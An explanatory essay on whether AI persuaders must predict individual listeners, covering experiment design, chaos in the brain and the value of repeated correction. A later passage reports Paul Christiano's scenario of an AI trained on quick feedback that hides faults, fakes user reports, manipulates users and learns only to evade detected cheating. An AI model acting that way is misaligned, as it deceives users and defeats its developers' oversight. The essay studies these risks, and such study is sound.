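# How far AI systems can model and shape individual audience reactions in persuasion

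## How persuasion is measured and what modelling a listener means

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people think or do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. The persuasion usually takes place in a typed conversation. The persuader is the human or AI system that tries to change a person's opinion or behaviour, and that person is the listener, whom papers often call the "persuadee" or "target".

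Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems changed stated opinions more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. How the systems do it is less clear. Suppose a listener rates her support for a 20 mph speed limit at 50 out of 100, chats with an AI system for a quarter of an hour and then rates it at 61. The system may have had a detailed picture of her beliefs and worries, used arguments that work on most people without knowing anything about her in particular, or started out knowing nothing about her and learned from her replies.

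The limits of AI persuasion depend partly on whether a system must accurately predict a listener's reactions to persuade her. If it must, people whom nobody can predict are hard to persuade, and keeping her personal data private gives the listener some protection. If general arguments are enough, neither unpredictability nor privacy protects her much.

### The standard experiment

Researchers measure persuasion by asking people for a rating before and after they meet the persuader. A control group gives both ratings without meeting the persuader. In Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion studies, each listener answered three questions about a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. Software then randomly assigned the listener to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the control group. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes.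 Afterwards, the listener answered the same three questions. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or a machine.

The persuasive effect is the average outcome among people who met the persuader minus the average in the control group. Take a study in which the people who met the persuader go from an average of 50 to an average of 61, while the control group goes from 50 to 52. The first group rose by 11 points, but the control group rose by 2 with no persuader at all, so the persuasive effect is 9 points:

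(61 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 9

Ratings drift even without persuasion because people reconsider the question, place the slider less carefully, or guess what the researchers hope to see. Random assignment makes it reasonable to assume that the same drift would have occurred in both groups. If listeners could choose whether to talk to the persuader, those who were already wavering might do so more often, and the researchers would credit the persuader with changes that would have happened anyway.

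The measured effect also depends on what the control group does, so equal results from two studies do not necessarily show equal persuasiveness. Many of the studies in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) had a control group that saw no message. Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, which removes any effect of chatting itself. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues gave theirs information cards that already favoured one option. Their results therefore measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and the same AI system would probably show a smaller effect against those cards than against a neutral chat.

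Survey researchers used to worry about asking the same question before and after a message, because a listener might stick to her first answer to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared this design with asking only afterwards across six studies. The two tended to give the same results, but asking twice was much more precise because it takes account of where each person started, which removes a good deal of the variation between people.

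Some experiments also measure behaviour. In one study, Hackenburg and colleagues let listeners give any part of a £1 bonus to charity and compared the amounts with those given by the control group. The study had no earlier donation to subtract, so the comparison depends entirely on random assignment and on what people had said about the charity beforehand.

### What an average leaves open

An average change of 9 points can come from very different individual changes. Every listener might have moved by 9 points, or 30% might have moved by 30 while the rest did not move (0.3 × 30 = 9). The conversation might even have backfired on some people. If 65% of listeners rose by 20 points, 20% fell by 20 and the rest did not move, the average would still be 9.

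Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, illustrate the point with a doctor who expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points. Suppose 30% of patients survive without the drug and 55% with it. Among 1,000 patients,

- 300 might live either way, 450 might die either way, and the drug might save 250; or
- the drug might save 350 people and kill 100.

Saving a quarter of the patients and doing nothing for the others is very different from raising each patient's chance of survival by 25 percentage points, but the drug would produce the same survival rates in both cases.

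The individual effect is how much one person changed because of a message. Y(1) is the rating a listener would give at the end if she met the persuader, and Y(0) is the rating she would give if she did not. Her individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). She either meets the persuader or she doesn't, so one of the two ratings is always missing. This is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*).

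When people are randomly assigned to meet the persuader or join a control group, researchers can estimate the average effect by subtracting the control group's average Y(0) from the other group's average Y(1). This works because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Researchers can't calculate the effect on one person this way, since the data never show which Y(0) belongs with which Y(1). A wider spread of final ratings among the people who met the persuader would suggest that some of them moved much further than others, but researchers still couldn't tell which ones.

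Comparing a listener's ratings before and after the conversation doesn't show how much the persuader moved her. If she goes from 50 to 80, the persuader's effect may not be 30 points, because members of the control group also move, some of them up by 10 or 15 points and some down, and nobody knows how she would have moved in their place. Researchers can't run the test on her twice, once with the persuader and once without, because she can't forget the first conversation before the second test. Gelman and colleagues make the same point about experiments that put each person through both conditions, where the order of the conditions affects the answers.

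In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, 48% of listeners who initially opposed the policy stance supported it after talking to an AI system. Some of them might have changed their minds without any persuasion, so the figure may overstate how many the AI persuaded. Among people who would not support the persuader's side without the message, the share who would support it after the message is called the persuasion rate. Wang and colleagues explain that even a randomised experiment cannot recover that share without further assumptions.

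### Three kinds of knowledge

Modelling a listener means having a way to predict how her reaction would change if the persuader said something different. The prediction can be about people on average, a type of person, or that particular listener.

An invented example shows what each is worth. A persuader has two messages in favour of the 20 mph limit, one about children's safety and one about quieter streets. Half the listeners have young children. The persuasive effects, in points, are:

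| Message | Parents | Everyone else | All listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's safety | 14 | 4 | 9 |
| Quieter streets | 5 | 7 | 6 |

A persuader who knows only each message's average effect sends everyone the safety message and gets 9 points. One who also knows each message's effect on parents and on everyone else sends the safety message to parents and the other message to the rest, and gets 10.5. The extra knowledge adds 1.5 points only because the better message differs between the groups. If the safety message had been stronger for both, knowing who has children would have added nothing, even if one group had moved much further than the other.

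Learning how different kinds of people respond also requires large samples. Gelman and colleagues calculate that, under some reasonable assumptions, estimating a difference in effect between groups takes 16 times as many participants as estimating the average effect.

Knowing what will move a particular person requires more than knowing how their group responds on average. One mother in the example may regard any talk of children's safety as emotional blackmail and turn against the speed limit when she hears it. To predict that, a persuader would need to know something about her in particular, from a profile, earlier conversations or what she types.

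Individual effects are unobservable, so researchers have to test a claim to this last kind of knowledge indirectly. They can give one version of a persuader information about its listeners, withhold it from another, and compare the two persuasive effects. They can also ask an AI system to predict who will move most, then check whether those people moved further, relative to a control group, than the rest. Both tests still produce averages, over smaller and smaller groups. A large persuasive effect alone doesn't show that the persuader understood anyone individually, since the first persuader in the example got 9 of the available 10.5 points while treating all its listeners alike.

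### How far ahead a persuader must predict

Predictions also differ in their horizon, or how far ahead they look. The shortest horizon is the next reply, where the persuader predicts whether the listener will accept the point, object to it or leave. A longer one is the end of the conversation. Most experiments take their second rating then, so critics object that they capture only short-term change. The longest horizon covers months of later behaviour, such as whether the listener still supports the speed limit in the spring and votes for a councillor who promises it.

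How far ahead a prediction reaches is separate from whether it concerns one person or an average across many. A campaign with a follow-up survey may know how its leaflet affects average opinion after six months, yet have no idea how any one reader would respond on the day they read it. A good conversationalist may be able to predict that person's response but not the average effect months later. A claim that people are, or are not, predictable enough for AI to persuade them therefore means little unless it specifies the time horizon and whether it concerns one person or many.

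### Fixed plans and correction

An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance and carried out whatever happens. A heating timer that switches a boiler on at six and off at nine follows such a plan, so on a mild morning the house gets too hot. A thermostat uses closed-loop correction. It measures the temperature, switches the boiler on or off accordingly, and measures again, so each action depends on the result of the last.

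In persuasion, a leaflet or a series of emails written beforehand is an open-loop plan. A fundraiser at the door who hears "I can't afford that" and suggests a smaller gift is using closed-loop correction. Just as a thermostat works without a weather forecast, a persuader who can correct may not need to forecast how the conversation will end.

Correction, though, requires a decent sense of where the listener stands, and a polite listener may write "good point" without having changed their view at all. Correction also ends when contact does, so a persuader who wants to affect a vote months away must either plan for it or keep the conversation going.

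A chat format does not prove that an AI system is adjusting to the listener, because the system could work through its best arguments in a fixed order and largely ignore the replies. Human persuaders adapt to their audience as they speak. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, describes this kind of adaptation as still hard to model and evaluate in AI systems.

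A persuader can also use some listeners' reactions to improve the message for later ones. In an A/B test, an organisation shows different versions of a message to randomly chosen groups, compares the results and keeps the better version for later readers. No reader's own reaction changes what that reader sees.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person can in principle resist. Rational persuasion does this openly, with reasons and evidence, while manipulation does it covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason.

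Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. Most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each fits some everyday cases poorly. Nagging and guilt trips, for example, are hardly covert, yet people commonly count them as manipulation. Jones and Bergen also doubt that there is always a clear line, giving the example of a persuader who uses only true facts but selects those that suit the case.

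Most experiments do not separate rational persuasion from manipulation. A listener who moves 10 points because of good evidence produces the same data as one who moves 10 points out of baseless fear. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure of changed beliefs and behaviour has this limitation, and they separately counted manipulative cues in the AI system's messages. The frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. Knowledge of the listener can be used for either rational persuasion or manipulation. A persuader who learns that a listener fears losing her job can answer the fear with facts or make it worse.

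### The competing views

Jones and Bergen list many reasons language models might persuade well, including working out what others believe and want, access to information, fitting messages to the person, and rapid feedback. Researchers and commentators disagree about which of these matter and how far they can go. One proposed limit is chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow until nobody can forecast it. *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) presents an argument that if people are chaotic in this sense, no intelligence could reliably predict one person's behaviour over the long run, but it rejects the extreme claim that nothing about people is predictable. The usual reply is that a persuader needs to predict only a short way ahead if it can keep correcting. Others expect the largest gains from detailed knowledge of the listener, or from trial and feedback over many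 people, which requires no understanding of any one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues favour a simpler explanation for the systems they tested, that AI supplies more information in the same conversation than a human can. These views lead to different expectations about whether personal information increases the persuasive effect, how well AI predicts reactions, whether planning several turns ahead helps, and how much repeated testing adds. They also differ on whether AI would keep its lead over human experts if it could write no faster than they do, and on whether a changed rating lasts for months.

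## The view that unpredictable behaviour limits persuasion

In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson suspect that there is a fairly low limit on how well even a vastly intelligent AI could persuade a single listener, because chaos makes people's reactions hard to predict. They first apply this reasoning to a story they know only by word of mouth, told by some people who worry about advanced AI. In the story, an AI shut in a box says something to its keeper, who then speaks in a slightly different tone to the next person he meets, and a long chain of such effects ends in factories that build the means to kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson object that at least one link in the chain would be chaotic, so no intelligence could plan it, though they admit that few people's fears depend on the story.

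### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, a small error in what a forecaster knows about the present grows exponentially, which means that it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Take a quantity on a scale from 0 to 100, a measurement that is off by 0.1, and an error that doubles with each step. After n steps,

error = 0.1 × 2ⁿ

After five steps the error is 3.2 points and the forecast is still useful. After ten it is 102.4 points, larger than the whole scale, so the forecast is no better than a guess.

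Better measurement helps little. If the error doubles at each step, an instrument ten times as precise lowers the starting error from 0.1 to 0.01, but the error takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more steps to reach the same size.

| Starting error | Steps until the error reaches 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 13.3 |
| 0.001 | 16.6 |
| 0.0001 | 19.9 |

Forecasting twice as far ahead therefore requires measurements a thousand times as precise. Even a forecaster who understood the system's rules perfectly would have this problem, because the error comes from the measurements and would grow just as fast.

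Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a physical case. A ball rolls without friction among three round discs, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the next. Two balls on almost the same path hit a disc at slightly different points on its curved edge, so they rebound at slightly different angles and drift apart on the way to the next disc. With these dimensions, the gap between them grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is

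5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 0.024 m

or 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disc. One ball would strike the disc in the centre and the other would miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out a more precise launch, so no player, however intelligent, can predict the ball's path among the discs for more than 12 bounces.

Some people are nevertheless very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to the flippers. The limit on prediction applies to one part of the table, and good players mostly keep the ball out of that part. A persuader might do something similar by sticking to subjects on which people react predictably.

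### Why a simulated listener would drift from the real one

The most direct way to find out what would persuade a listener would be to test messages on a copy of her. Whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology, would simulate one person's brain on a computer in enough detail that the simulation behaves as she does. A persuader could try a thousand messages on the copy, resetting it after each one, and use the most effective on the real person. An exact copy would even avoid the fundamental problem of causal inference, since the persuader could run it both with and without a message and compare the results.

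AI Impacts argues that chaos prevents AI systems from persuading people in this way. Its *Chaos in Humans* collects evidence at scales from single cells to the whole brain. Single neurons can behave chaotically in conditions close to those in a living animal. In a small network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the state of the cells doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity during epileptic seizures, it doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether such recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or only noise, but noise would also make forecasting harder.

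From this, AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within a second. That is fair for the guinea pig cells, where an error doubles at least 100 times in a second. At the seizure rate it doubles only two or three times, so a good copy might keep up for several seconds. Neither is long enough for a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, or 840 seconds. If uncertainty doubled every half second throughout, it would double 1,680 times, and the copy's starting error would have to be smaller by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰⁰ for it to stay accurate to the end. (A persuader who adjusts after each reply would not need so long a forecast.)

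Without an accurate copy of a person, a persuader can't find the best message by trying options on the copy first. AI Impacts thinks chaos would also make it harder to find an adversarial attack on a person, meaning an image or text built to trigger one particular response. The persuader would be left with the methods people already use, which are imagining themselves in the other person's place and relying on rules of thumb about how people behave. AI Impacts compares this with weather forecasting, where averages from past years beat a detailed simulation of the atmosphere more than about ten days ahead. Rules of thumb may likewise beat a detailed simulation of a brain. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, might be better at persuasion than people are, but AI Impacts finds it plausible that "the ceiling here is fairly low". It suggests checking this by looking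 at the most effective brainwashing that humans have carried out on one another, but had not done so, so the low ceiling is a conjecture.

It also adds some caveats. Some of the brain activity behind a behaviour may not be chaotic. Where it is chaotic, its statistics may still be predictable, just as climate can be predictable when weather isn't. And because people's brains are built in much the same way, imagining another person's reaction may work better than running a simulation with a different structure. If so, human persuaders have an advantage, though not one large enough to put them ahead in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

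Although chaos rules out predicting a listener's exact reaction, predictable statistics would be enough for a good deal of persuasion. Suppose a persuader simulates 100 slightly different copies of a listener, and an argument about children's safety wins over 70 of them while one about quieter streets wins over 40. The safety argument would be the better choice even if no single simulation matched what the real listener does. The method fails if those percentages also shift unpredictably from moment to moment, or if the range of possible reactions is too vast to sample. AI Impacts raises both possibilities but makes no strong claim about whether the statistics are chaotic too.

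Neither was feasible when AI Impacts wrote. Researchers had known since 1986 how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* connect, but still had no simulation that behaved like the worm. The AI systems that beat Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters had no copies of their listeners' brains, so limits on what such copies could do don't apply to the methods those systems used.

### What extra intelligence is worth over long horizons

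A persuader that can't predict perfectly may still predict better than its rivals. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that this advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for the next few days, but far enough ahead neither beats a rule of thumb, which takes only modest skill to follow. They think the same holds for companies and countries, where results depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. They call such systems chaotic without claiming that they meet the full mathematical definition. On this view, an AI system would have a bigger advantage over people as an engineer, whose design others can test before building it, than as a chief executive, whose strategy may take ten years to prove right or wrong.

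In support, they cite the average cognitive scores of Swedish men in different occupations, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Occupation | Average score | Horizon, as Barak and Edelman class it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | Longer |
| Mayors | 6.2 | Longer |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | Longer |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | Longer |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | Longer |
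| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | Shorter |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | Shorter |
| Economists | 7.0 | Shorter |
| Doctors | 7.4 | Shorter |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

AI Impacts thinks the essay points to something interesting but interprets the scores differently. Finding and using good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is still difficult, so the skill needed to do as well as possible doesn't have to fall, even if each extra bit of intelligence helps less. And if chief executives also need something else, such as charisma, companies will pass over some of the cleverest candidates for more charismatic ones, which would produce the same scores whatever the horizon. AI Impacts also doubts the essay's larger conclusion that people using AI tools for short tasks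 could compete with a superintelligence. It argues that people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses scores from tests that the Swedish army gave to young men, most of them aged 18. The top score of 9 covers the best 4%, so the data can't separate the top 0.1% from the rest of that group. But an occupation that recruited only from the top 0.1% would average 9, and no occupation's average is close to that. Barak and Edelman are therefore right that leaders are not all at the extreme.

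It is less clear that the horizon is the reason. Among chief executives, average scores rise with firm size, although running a bigger firm means dealing with more people who are hard to predict. Army psychologists also gave many of the men a leadership score, based on an interview about qualities like social maturity and emotional stability. In Dal Bó and colleagues' comparison, mayors, members of parliament and chief executives had higher leadership scores than academic economists and political scientists, who were near the bottom. That fits AI Impacts' suggestion that leaders need a mixture of qualities. The comparison also covers only who held each job, not how well they did it, let alone what a mind beyond the human range would add.

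Barak and Edelman are sceptical about social manipulation. They write that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows how quickly an advantage in intelligence stops helping. However, a listener can follow an argument, unlike a dog. They also expect AI to do best on short tasks with measurable results, and the standard persuasion experiment is such a task, since it consists of a fifteen-minute conversation followed by a rating. By the same reasoning, AI would have a much smaller advantage in a plan to change how someone votes next year.

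### Whether chaotic neurons make answers unpredictable

A persuader needs to know whether the listener will accept an argument, not which neurons will fire. Chaos in the brain limits persuasion only if tiny differences among neurons grow into differences in what the listener says or does, and this is the least secure step in the argument. AI Impacts acknowledges that for uncertainty about atoms to affect behaviour, every level of the brain, from molecules to cells to networks, would have to amplify it. If the fluctuations average out at any one level, they don't reach the levels above. AI Impacts thinks amplification at every level is likely in some important part of the brain in some circumstances, but concedes that this is hard to show.

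Averaging can remove much uncertainty. If 10,000 neurons each fired or stayed silent at random, like fair coins, nobody could predict any one of them, but the share that fired would be between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. This works only if the neurons fluctuate independently. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* describes averaging over a population as a common assumption. The field still debates whether the brain encodes information in the number of spikes (neurons' brief electrical pulses) or in their exact timing. If timing matters, averaging would lose part of the information.

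Averaging over time may also work. RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, describes an experiment in which two scientists fed information about an object's location into a simulated network with chaotic dynamics. The neurons fired irregularly from moment to moment, but how often each one fired over a longer period carried usable information about the object's location.

Experiments on mice give some support to both sides. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* describes an experiment in which researchers used light to make a single neuron fire. Activity spread rapidly through the surrounding network, so a very small disturbance can have wide effects. Yet the researchers could tell from the network's response where the disturbance had begun, despite large fluctuations. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues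 (2015) recorded neurons that respond when a mouse touches something with its whiskers. The responses often varied as little from one touch to the next as is theoretically possible.

Input from outside can also make a chaotic network more regular. One study in the evidence AI Impacts collected found that rabbits' smell-processing neurons fire chaotically until the animal meets a smell it has learned, and then fire in a regular pattern. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a similar effect in a mathematical model. The model's neurons are connected at random, and the network is chaotic on its own when the connections are strong enough. When the researchers fed a weak rhythmic signal into every neuron, the network produced a regular response with chaotic fluctuations on top. A signal five times as strong removed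 the chaos completely.

Later models show that this does not always work. *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023) shows that a signal that reaches too small a share of the neurons can't remove the chaos, however strong it is. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) shows that when excitation and inhibition balance, a signal common to all the neurons has to be much stronger to suppress the chaos, because inhibition inside the network cancels most of it. A steady rhythm is a far simpler input than a paragraph about speed limits, so these models can't show how a listener's brain responds to an argument.

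*Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather*, an essay in The Transmitter about treating brain disorders, put that comparison to 14 experts on complex systems. Several replied that the brain, unlike a hurricane, constantly regulates itself. Rajan wrote that neural circuits can reduce their own chaos when they attend to even subtle sensory input, and that recordings from a number of brain areas have confirmed what theory predicted. Another expert pointed out that a chaotic system may stay within a tiny fraction of its possible states, even when nobody can tell which of those states it will be in.

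Errors in predicting a listener's reaction can grow only until they are as wide as the range of reactions she could have. If her rating would end up between 55 and 65 whatever her neurons did, a persuader who knew nothing about her brain could guess 60 and be off by at most 5 points. Experiments that compare predicted answers with real ones are needed to find out how narrow these ranges are.

Chaos would matter most for a listener who is almost exactly undecided, since a stray fluctuation could tip her either way and no persuader could predict which. But someone trying to persuade many such people doesn't need to predict what each one will do. If a message raises each person's chance of agreeing from 50% to 59%, about 90 more people in every 1,000 will agree.

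## The view that short-range prediction with repeated correction is enough

Some critics of the chaos argument, including several who replied to Heninger's pinball post, accept that people are hard to forecast but deny that this protects them from persuasion. One reply quotes a remark by the writer Gwern that professional players can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they get tired. They would play just as well if the ball's path among the discs were predictable for six bounces instead of 12, because they keep the ball where they can control it. On this view, a persuader needs only a rough idea of how the listener will react next and the chance to adjust after she does.

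### Control without a forecast

The longest reply under Heninger's post describes machines that control unstable systems by acting quickly, with little skill at prediction. A tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, holds a plasma so chaotic that it would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Its control system isn't very sophisticated, but it reacts quickly enough to contain the plasma. A robot hand from the Ishikawa laboratory also relies on speed to win at rock-paper-scissors. It uses a high-speed camera to see which shape the opponent's hand is forming, then makes the shape that beats it. A human player might instead guess the opponent's next move using theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes and wants.

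The reply's author concludes that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can compensate for one another. A controller that acts very often can manage with poor forecasts and weak corrections, while one that acts rarely needs good forecasts or strong corrections.

A controller can also leave much of the world unpredicted. The same author imagines a choice between an action that leads to complete chaos and one that always earns the highest reward. A learning system would settle on the rewarding action and never need to find out what happens after the other. Likewise, a persuader who finds that a listener responds well to arguments about children's safety doesn't need to know how she would respond to arguments about traffic law.

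Human manipulators already succeed this way without simulating anyone's brain. A telephone fraudster may know nothing about the person who picks up except the number. He tries an opening, listens for worry or suspicion, and carries on or hangs up. But part of his success comes from finding people who are easy to persuade. If he hangs up on nine sceptics and robs the tenth person he calls, that doesn't show he could persuade anyone he chose.

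### Nine turns with and without correction

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much correction can help. A listener's attitude starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an AI persuader wants it to be at 60 after nine turns. The persuader has a plan that would achieve this if nothing unforeseen happened. But in every turn something unforeseen, perhaps a memory or a noise in the next room, shifts her attitude by a random amount. The shifts have a standard deviation of 4 points, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than 4 points in either direction. Upward and downward shifts are equally likely, and each is independent of the earlier ones.

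If the persuader sticks to its plan, the shifts accumulate. Some of them cancel out, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of turns:

√(9 × 4²) = √144 = 12 points

If the persuader sees where the listener stands after each turn and corrects for any shift in the next, only the shift from the last turn is left uncorrected. The typical error is then 4 points, even though the persuader predicted none of the nine shifts.

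In this model, the average listener ends at 60 with or without correction, because the ups and downs balance across many listeners. An experiment that measured only the average persuasive effect would therefore find no difference between the two persuaders. Correction matters when an outcome depends on crossing a threshold. If listeners who end above 50 sign a petition, and the shifts follow a bell curve, 80% sign under the fixed plan and 99% sign with full correction.

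The model assumes that the persuader has an effective way to influence the listener, can see her reaction, and stays in contact with her. It also makes the strong assumption that the persuader can undo any setback in a single turn. The table shows what happens if the persuader can close only part of the gap each turn.

| Share of the gap closed each turn | Typical error after nine turns | Listeners who sign |
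|---|---|---|
| None (fixed plan) | 12.0 points | 80% |
| 10% | 8.5 points | 88% |
| 25% | 6.0 points | 95% |
| 50% | 4.6 points | 98% |
| All of it | 4.0 points | 99% |

Even weak influence over the listener helps a good deal, since closing a quarter of the gap each turn halves the error. But if the listener no longer believes anything the persuader tells her, seeing her reactions doesn't help the persuader.

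Random drift is also milder than chaos, in which existing errors multiply. If every error doubled from one turn to the next, on top of the random shifts, the fixed plan would be off by about 1,200 points on a 100-point scale. Full correction would still leave an error of 4 points, because it removes each error before it can double. But a weak lever would no longer be enough, because the persuader would have to close more than half of the gap each turn to keep the errors from growing without limit. Acting twice as often would partly make up for a weak lever, since the persuader would then need to close only a little over 29% of the gap each time.

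Seeing the reaction is harder in practice than in the model, because the persuader has to infer the listener's attitude from what she types. Random misreadings do limited harm. If they have a standard deviation of 3 points, the typical error rises from 4 to 5, and the standard deviation would have to reach about 11 points before correction was no better than the fixed plan. A consistent misreading is worse, because checking more often doesn't correct it. If a polite listener always seems 10 points more convinced than she is, the persuader will leave her at about 50, where she started, and believe the conversation succeeded.

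### When contact ends and other people push back

Once the persuader loses contact with the listener, errors build up again. After eight more shifts of the same size, the typical error is back at 12 points, as large as if the persuader had never corrected anything. If the listener's attitude drifts as much in a day as it did in a turn, this takes eight days. A persuader who depends on constant correction would therefore lose much of its control over someone it couldn't reach for that long.

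The system might get round this by leaving the listener with a source of correction that continues after the first conversation. For example, if she joins a local road-safety group, its members will answer her doubts long afterwards.

But other people can correct in the opposite direction, and they don't need to forecast her reactions any more than the persuader does. Suppose her husband dislikes the speed limit and every evening talks her halfway back to her old view. A 10-point gain shrinks to 0.3 points after five evenings (10 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.3). He may be much less intelligent than the AI system, but he sees her every day, and if correction matters more than prediction, the advantage goes to whoever has the most contact with the listener. An AI assistant that she talks to daily would therefore be in a much stronger position than one that she talks to only once.

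When a campaign on a public question gains ground, its opponents have a reason to try harder, which may cancel some of its effect. But persuasion can also build on itself, as when friends urge someone to have a drink and each friend who joins in encourages the next. And nobody can push back against a private conversation they don't know about.

### Longer aims from quick feedback

A persuader that works one reply at a time could still serve a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman doubt that the most powerful systems will need such goals, though they present their claims as only more likely true than false. *Mechanism 1*, a reply under their essay, describes how training on quick feedback might produce long-term goals anyway. Its author is almost certainly the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, because Edelman, answering as benedelman, asks him whether this is the scenario from his earlier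 post, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which is by paulfchristiano.

Christiano imagines a company that trains an AI system to write software. The company could have people read the code and judge the system's explanations, or it could run the code and see what users report in the first hour. He expects companies will often choose the second method because it works better. But it also rewards code that looks successful in that hour because it hides faults, fakes user reports or manipulates users. Months later the company discovers some of these tricks and trains the system on them as bad examples. The system may learn not to cheat, or it may learn only to avoid cheating that people would later catch. In the second case it has acquired an aim that extends over months, although the company only wanted help with a short task.

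The same could happen to an AI persuader. Suppose its makers train it on listeners' ratings at the end of each chat, and it learns to get people to agree for the moment. A month later, the makers find that most listeners have returned to their old views, so they add a follow-up survey to the training. The new training rewards lasting persuasion, but it also rewards anything else that makes listeners give the desired survey answers.

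Edelman objects that companies would have to ignore a problem that was hurting them. He argues that even a superhuman system would find it very hard to hide the damage completely, and that using a dishonest AI system is like having a dishonest employee, which firms already take expensive steps to avoid. Christiano replies that a company can quickly train away any fault common enough to cost it money without finding out whether the system has become honest or only more careful, and that competition would push firms towards this quick fix. He puts the chance of a significant problem of this kind at 40% if developers keep using roughly the methods of 2022, but calls the number a wild guess. Edelman says a major reason he doubts his own thesis is the lack of good evidence on how much intelligence helps with long-term strategy.

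One reader asked how a system trained only on short tasks could understand long-term planning. Christiano answered that language models learn by predicting the next word and still have a reasonable grasp of how events unfold over long periods. Such a system could therefore have long-term aims, but this wouldn't make the distant future easier to forecast. It would still have to stay in contact with the listener or rely on effects that last without further contact.

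Developers can also try to keep a system's aims short-term. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner describes a training method in which an overseer scores each step by its expected long-term effects, and the system gets no extra reward for what actually happens later. This removes the incentive to set something up now for a reward several steps ahead. Lindner adds that the system may still seek approval by bad means within a single step. A persuader trained this way would have no reason to win a listener's trust today to exploit next week, but it could still mislead the listener in a single reply.

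### A small lead over many conversations

People have been persuading one another for as long as they have had language, and evolution probably favoured those who did it well. It may therefore be harder for AI to get far ahead of people in persuasion than in mathematics, but it may not need a large lead. A commenter on Heninger's post argues that an AI system has to beat humans, not physics. The commenter imagines the best human pinball player with perfect timing and no tiredness, distraction or illness. That player would win almost every competition, and if they could also play in many places at once, other people would never win.

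Suppose two campaigns compete for undecided voters, and the one with the better persuader has a 52% chance of winning each voter. This advantage is barely noticeable with a single voter, but the campaign's chance of winning a majority grows with the number of voters, to about 62% with 100, 89% with 1,000 and more than 99.9% with 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the voters decide independently. If a newspaper exposes a misleading claim that the AI system has made to all of them, thousands may turn away together, and the large number of conversations gives much less protection against bad luck. Using the same system everywhere makes such shared failures more likely. The calculation also assumes that the campaigns reach the same number of people, since a campaign that wins 52% of the voters it meets will lose to one that wins 48% of twice as many.

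Another participant in the discussion compares this with the board game Go, in which a weaker player can start with extra stones. An average player with enough extra stones will beat any opponent, however intelligent. In persuasion, the extra stones might be money, an established reputation or years of friendship with the listener. The reply is that people are giving AI systems as many of these advantages as they can. For example, a company that puts its chatbot on millions of phones gives it more contact with listeners than any human persuader has.

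### What a system can learn from text

Sceptics also doubt that AI systems are learning how to steer people at all. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote to one another, which records how conversations went but not how the same listener would have reacted to a different message. A speech that drew thousands of admiring comments may have had an audience that already agreed with it. One commenter on Heninger's post compares learning from text to playing pinball by telling someone else when to press the flipper, since good control requires measuring and acting directly.

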